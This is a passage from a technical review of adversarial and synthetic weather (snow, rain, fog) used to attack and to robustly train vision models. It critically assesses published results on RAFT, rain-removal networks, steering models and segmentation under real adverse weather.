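None of the attack studies estimates how likely its optimised weather is, and neither better physics nor faster computers would show this. Specifying a rainfall rate helps because weather records show how often each rate occurs. The rate still needs checking against those records, because both papers on physics-based rain call 100 mm per hour a typical autumn shower, although the 2019 paper also classes anything above 50 mm per hour as heavy rain.

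When the weather has few parameters, a tester can put a lower limit on the probability of the error by varying them around the values the attack found. Suppose there are six parameters, each equally likely to take any value in its range. If the error persists whenever each of them moves by up to 10% of its range in either direction, then at least $0.2^6$ of all the weather in those ranges causes it, or about 1 in 16,000. With 100 parameters, the same test guarantees only $0.2^{100}$, or about 1 in $10^{70}$, though the true share could be far higher.

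## Training on rendered weather

Training on rendered weather makes a model much less sensitive to weather from the same renderer, and sometimes to similar effects. The gains on real fog, rain and snow are small or hard to attribute to the rendered weather.

A developer can train on random weather or on optimised weather. With random weather, training looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss over the weather that the renderer normally produces, a distribution $P$:

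$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(I,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}\; L\big(f(R(I,w)),\,y\big).$$

Adversarial training replaces the average over weather with the worst case:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(I,y)}\, \max_{w \in W}\; L\big(f(R(I,w)),\,y\big).$$

The worst case depends on the model, which changes throughout training, so the optimiser has to search for new weather at every training step.

### RAFT trained with random snow

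Schmalfuss and colleagues retrained the optical flow network RAFT with random snow on 0, 50 or 100% of the frames from Sintel's "final" version, which includes effects such as motion blur. They then measured how far random and optimised weather moved each network's estimates from its estimates on clean frames. The table gives this distance (AEE) in pixels, first for random weather and then for optimised weather.

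| Share of frames with snow | Snow | Rain | Sparks | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.19 / 9.93 | 3.60 / 8.02 | 3.64 / 8.47 | 3.54 / 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.91 / 3.76 | 1.66 / 5.96 | 1.29 / 5.68 | 3.52 / 0.93 |
| 100% | 0.83 / 3.48 | 1.37 / 5.61 | 1.32 / 5.49 | 3.57 / 1.04 |

Retraining RAFT with snow on half the frames cuts the disturbance from random snow by 78% and from optimised snow by 62%. Optimised snow then disturbs RAFT slightly less than random snow did before the retraining. The retraining also helps against rain and sparks, but less, especially against optimised rain, where the disturbance falls by only 26%. It doesn't make RAFT more robust to fog. The training labels probably still described the motion of the clear scene, in which case RAFT learned to ignore small bright particles. That would help with raindrops and sparks but not with large, faint puffs of fog.

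The figures for optimised weather may somewhat overstate the benefit of retraining. Schmalfuss and colleagues ran the attacks on 115 frame pairs from Sintel's training set, so the retrained networks had already seen those scenes, many of them with snow. The random-weather figures don't have this problem because they come from Sintel's test set.

Adding snow to half the training frames seems better than adding it to all of them for accuracy without added weather. At 50%, the error falls slightly on Sintel's clean version (from 1.642 to 1.589 pixels), on its final version (from 3.167 to 3.155) and on KITTI (from 5.65% to 5.54% of pixels with a large error). At 100%, the error on the clean version falls further, to 1.551, but it rises to 3.384 on the final version and 5.69% on KITTI. Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that snow on half the frames improves generalisation as well as robustness.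 The KITTI result is weak evidence of generalisation, because it comes from KITTI's training set, which this phase of RAFT's training probably also used. The differences at 50% are small enough that repeating the training might reverse some of them.

Random snow doesn't depend on the network, so a developer can render it once, store the images and train as usual. An attack with $K$ steps needs $K$ forward and backward passes through the network before each ordinary training step, so training takes about $K+1$ times as much compute. The snow attack takes 750 steps, which would make it impractical to use in full during training.

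Shorter attacks make adversarial training feasible. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers against 10-step versions of their fog and snow attacks, then tested them with 200-step versions. For each batch of images, they chose random wrong classes as targets, drew an attack size between zero and a maximum, and updated the classifier on the attacked images alone. On each of their eight attacks, the best of their 48 adversarially trained models scored above 80, on a scale where 100 matches the reference models trained against that attack.

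Schmalfuss and colleagues do not report training a network on optimised snow. They argue that adversarial training takes much longer and often lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but they base this on experience with pixel noise. Their experiment shows that random snow works well for the computation it takes, but not whether a 10-step snow attack during training would have lowered the 3.76 further.

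### Rain removal trained on optimised rain

Zhai and colleagues left the classifiers unchanged and trained networks to remove rain from images before classification. These networks learn from pairs of rainy and clean images, and the researchers used optimised rain to make the rainy images more varied.

For each training image, the program generates $k$ optimised rain layers $R_1, \dots, R_k$, each from a new random scatter of specks. It draws positive weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution, then adds the weighted layers to an image $\hat X$:

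$$X^{\text{ar}} = \hat X + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i.$$

The program chooses at random whether $\hat X$ is the clean image or a version that already has ordinary synthetic rain.

Mixing makes each layer fainter. With three equally weighted layers, a streak that could brighten a pixel by 0.3 brightens it by at most 0.1. This is closer to a real streak, but the mixture may no longer fool the classifier, because the optimiser tuned each layer to work alone and at full strength. The method is therefore more like random augmentation with unusual rain than like adversarial training.

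The first test uses the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) to measure how closely the cleaned images match the true clean ones. For brightness between 0 and 1, PSNR is $10\log_{10}(1/\text{MSE})$, where MSE is the mean squared error, so a higher value means a closer match. Zhai and colleagues tested two rain-removal networks, PreNet and EfDeRain, on two collections of synthetic rain.

| Network | Extra rain in training | Rain100H | Rain1400 |
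|---|---|---|---|
| PreNet | none | 29.44 | 32.56 |
| PreNet | mixed ordinary layers | 30.10 | 32.29 |
| PreNet | mixed optimised layers | 30.65 | 32.95 |
| EfDeRain | none | 30.35 | 32.06 |
| EfDeRain | mixed ordinary layers | 30.62 | 32.49 |
| EfDeRain | mixed optimised layers | 31.04 | 32.72 |

For PreNet on Rain100H, the optimised layers raise PSNR by 1.21 dB, which is about 24% less squared error. Ordinary layers give more than half of that gain. Across the four comparisons, optimised layers beat ordinary ones by 0.23 to 0.66 dB. SSIM, which compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images, improves by 0.003 to 0.011 over training without extra rain.

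Even the advantage over ordinary layers may not come from optimisation. The ordinary rain probably came from a different generator, so the optimised layers also added a new style of streak. Training with unoptimised layers from the same generator as the optimised ones would separate the two effects.

The second test measures how well classifiers recognise the cleaned images. These are accuracies in percent under the heavier of the two ordinary rains from the attack study.

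| Images | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.9 | 97.1 | 99.8 | 96.0 |
| Rainy | 54.5 | 56.8 | 58.4 | 56.0 |
| Cleaned by PreNet | 82.4 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 84.7 |
| Cleaned by PreNet trained on optimised rain | 85.6 | 87.4 | 88.5 | 87.2 |

Ordinary rain removal recovers 27 to 29 points, and training on optimised rain adds about 3 more. EfDeRain gives almost the same results. Zhai and colleagues don't repeat this test with mixed ordinary rain layers, so the extra 3 points could come from variety alone.

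All the test rain is synthetic and unoptimised. The obvious test of a defence against optimised rain is to optimise new rain through the rain remover and the classifier together, then measure how often the classifier still fails. The evaluation includes neither this test nor one on photographs of real rain.

### Steering models retrained on generated fog

The two steering models improved the most in these experiments. Machiraju and Balasubramanian used their CycleGAN, trained to mislead the models, to make foggy versions of the training images. They retrained the models on these and tested them on foggy versions of the test images. The average deviation fell from 1.81 to 0.17 radians for AutoPilot and from 1.88 to 0.20 for the Comma AI network.

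The same method produced the fog for training and testing. The paper doesn't describe training a new generator against the retrained models, so these figures show only that the models learned to handle one known kind of fog. A new attack might produce another kind that misleads them just as badly. RAFT's test was harder because its snow was random in training and optimised in testing.

The generated images may also contain clues that real fog would not, since a CycleGAN can leave faint traces of the clear road in them. A steering model trained on thousands of such images could learn to use these traces. Machiraju and Balasubramanian don't report a test on real foggy drives with recorded steering angles, which could rule this out. They also don't give the retrained models' error on clear roads, so retraining may have made steering worse in ordinary weather.

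Even in the familiar fog, some errors probably remain large. The Comma AI result is 0.20 ± 0.7 radians, and if the 0.7 is a standard deviation, a few errors are much larger than the average. For example, a model that was exactly right on about 92% of images and off by 2.65 radians on the rest would have the same mean and standard deviation. For a car, the size and duration of the large errors matter more than the average error.

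### Whether training against pixel noise also protects against weather

Adversarial training against Lp attacks is a standard defence. In 2019, Kang and colleagues tested whether it also works against six attacks not used in training: fog, snow, a warp that shifts parts of the image, changes to JPEG-compressed data, a striped texture called Gabor noise, and an $L_1$ pixel attack.

They scored a model against each attack as they had against fog, by comparing its accuracy with that of models trained against the same attack. The mean of the six scores measures protection against attacks the developer didn't foresee. The table shows this mean for ResNet-50 models trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet against increasingly strong $L_\infty$ noise.

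| Noise limit in training, grey levels | Clean accuracy, % | Score on $L_\infty$ noise | Mean score on six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| no adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The mean score triples at first, then falls from 42.3 to 31.8 as training gets stronger. Over the same range, the score on $L_\infty$ noise rises from 72.1 to 88.1. A developer who tested only on that noise would choose a model that had lost much of its protection against everything else. Kang and colleagues interpret the fall as overfitting to one kind of distortion. Lower accuracy on clean images probably contributes too, because it leaves less accuracy to keep under attack.

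Only two of the six attacks, fog and snow, simulate weather. Training against $L_2$ noise raised the mean to 50.7 and substantially improved the scores on every attack except fog. Fog may be the exception because it changes brightness over large areas, whereas the snow attack adds small bright dots that resemble pixel noise. Training against $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ noise together took twice as much computation and raised the mean only to 50.9.

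Simple random edits did help with fog. AugMix, an augmentation method that blends several randomly edited copies of each training image, raised a ResNet-50's fog score from 15.8 to 28.6 and its snow score from 11.9 to 24.7. Accuracy on clean images also rose slightly, from 94.2% to 95.1%. Pretraining a larger network on about a billion images brought similar gains, from 14.1 to 26.2 on fog and from 12.4 to 20.3 on snow. (These networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table.)

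The 2023 revision, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, replaces the mean score with plain average accuracy over eight attacks, including snow but not fog. An ordinary ResNet-50 averages 1.6%. With $L_\infty$ training at 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, the averages are 6.4%, 7.9% and 10.0%. This steady rise is consistent with the earlier fall, since the old score dropped clearly only at 16 and 32 grey levels and the new table stops at 8. $L_2$ training again does better, averaging 13.9% at its strongest setting.

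On snow alone, the strongest $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ training in the revision raises a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.1% to 15.6% and 15.4%, respectively, so most snowy images are still misclassified. Clean accuracy falls from 76.1% to about 55%. In the revision's CIFAR-10 tests, adding PixMix, an augmentation method, to training against $L_\infty$ noise raises average accuracy from 37.3% to 45.1%.

Training against pixel noise gave no visible protection against rain. Zhai and colleagues optimised rain and noise against an ordinary Inception v3, then tested both on several classifiers, including ordinary and noise-trained versions of Inception-ResNet v2. The noise attack's success rate was 46.4% on the ordinary version and 7.0% on the noise-trained one, while the rain attack's success rate rose from 50.1% to 59.2%. Most of the transferred rain's effect on ordinary classifiers comes from the rain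 itself rather than its optimisation, and learning to resist faint noise doesn't help a classifier recognise objects behind bright streaks. Testing the noise-trained classifiers on unoptimised rain would check this explanation.

### Training on synthetic weather and testing on real weather

The experiments that optimise weather against a model test only on rendered images, while the studies that test on real bad weather train on synthetic weather that wasn't optimised this way. A researcher could combine the two approaches by training one network on random weather and another on optimised weather from the same renderer, then testing both on real photographs.

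The most informative real-weather test comes from the engineering company Bosch. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) trained a generative network to turn real, clear street photographs into fog, rain, snow and night scenes. For training data, they used the driving simulator CARLA to produce matching views of a scene in different conditions, and made some of them more realistic with a diffusion model. The photographs' original labels stayed valid after conversion.

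They tested on ACDC, which contains real street photographs in those four conditions. The task was semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel a class such as road or car. The score, in percent, is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. All the models in the table also trained on ACDC's clear photographs.

| Added training images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Clear |
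|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.48 | 78.65 | 76.97 | 57.81 | 78.57 |
| Simple image effects | 83.32 | 79.51 | 77.79 | 60.61 | 78.20 |
| Full synthetic set | 83.35 | 78.98 | 77.85 | 60.48 | 81.72 |
| Real bad-condition photographs | 85.53 | 82.35 | 82.54 | 62.12 | 78.82 |

The full synthetic set raises the overall score from 75.09 to 76.48, mostly through gains at night (2.67 points) and in clear conditions (3.15). Scores fall slightly in fog and rise by only 0.33 points in rain and 0.88 in snow. Real photographs raise scores by 2.05 points in fog, 3.70 in rain and 5.57 in snow, so synthetic images provide about a tenth of the benefit of real ones in rain and a sixth in snow. This comparison is a little unfair to rendering, because the real photographs also show new streets and objects. The gains are averages over ten runs, and Shapiro and colleagues tested them at a significance threshold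 of 0.1, looser than the usual 0.05.

The simple fog effect is 2,000 semi-transparent blobs scattered without regard to distance, and the simple rain effect is short slanted lines plus some blur and darkening. Training on the simple effects alone works as well in fog and snow as training on the full set, which includes them, and better in rain. At least for this model, the simulator and the generative networks added no measurable benefit in bad weather.

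A separate test with an object detector suggests that the type of synthetic weather hardly matters. When Shapiro and colleagues added real photographs of a single condition, real rain was the best preparation for rain, with an average precision of 35.86. Synthetic rain gave 31.85 on the same real rainy images, slightly less than synthetic fog (32.13). For real fog, synthetic night images (48.40) worked better than synthetic fog (46.45). If the renderings had captured what makes rain difficult, training on rain should have helped most in rain. The gains look more like those from general variety. (The fog results are odd in any case, because real fog photographs were worse preparation for fog than real rain or snow. Fog scenes in ACDC contain fewer hard objects.)

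*AutoAWG* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain, but its generator, a video diffusion model, had already been trained on real bad weather. The training data came from ACDC's photographs and from nuScenes, a driving dataset with real rain and night scenes. (Hu and Zhou's team is not the one that evolved rain against CLIP models.) The system redraws a driving video in a chosen kind of weather while keeping vehicles, pedestrians and signs in place, so the original labels still apply.

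Adding sunny, rainy and night versions to the nuScenes training data raised a camera-based 3D detector's mean average precision from 35.53 to 37.52. Hu and colleagues report this result for the whole validation set, which mixes weather and times of day, and don't say how much of the gain came in rain. Rain may offer little room for improvement, because another detector result in the paper, for the original frames, is 34.4 in rain and 18.0 at night, compared with 35.5 overall. The baseline detector was trained on the original data alone, so part of the two-point gain may come from having more images.
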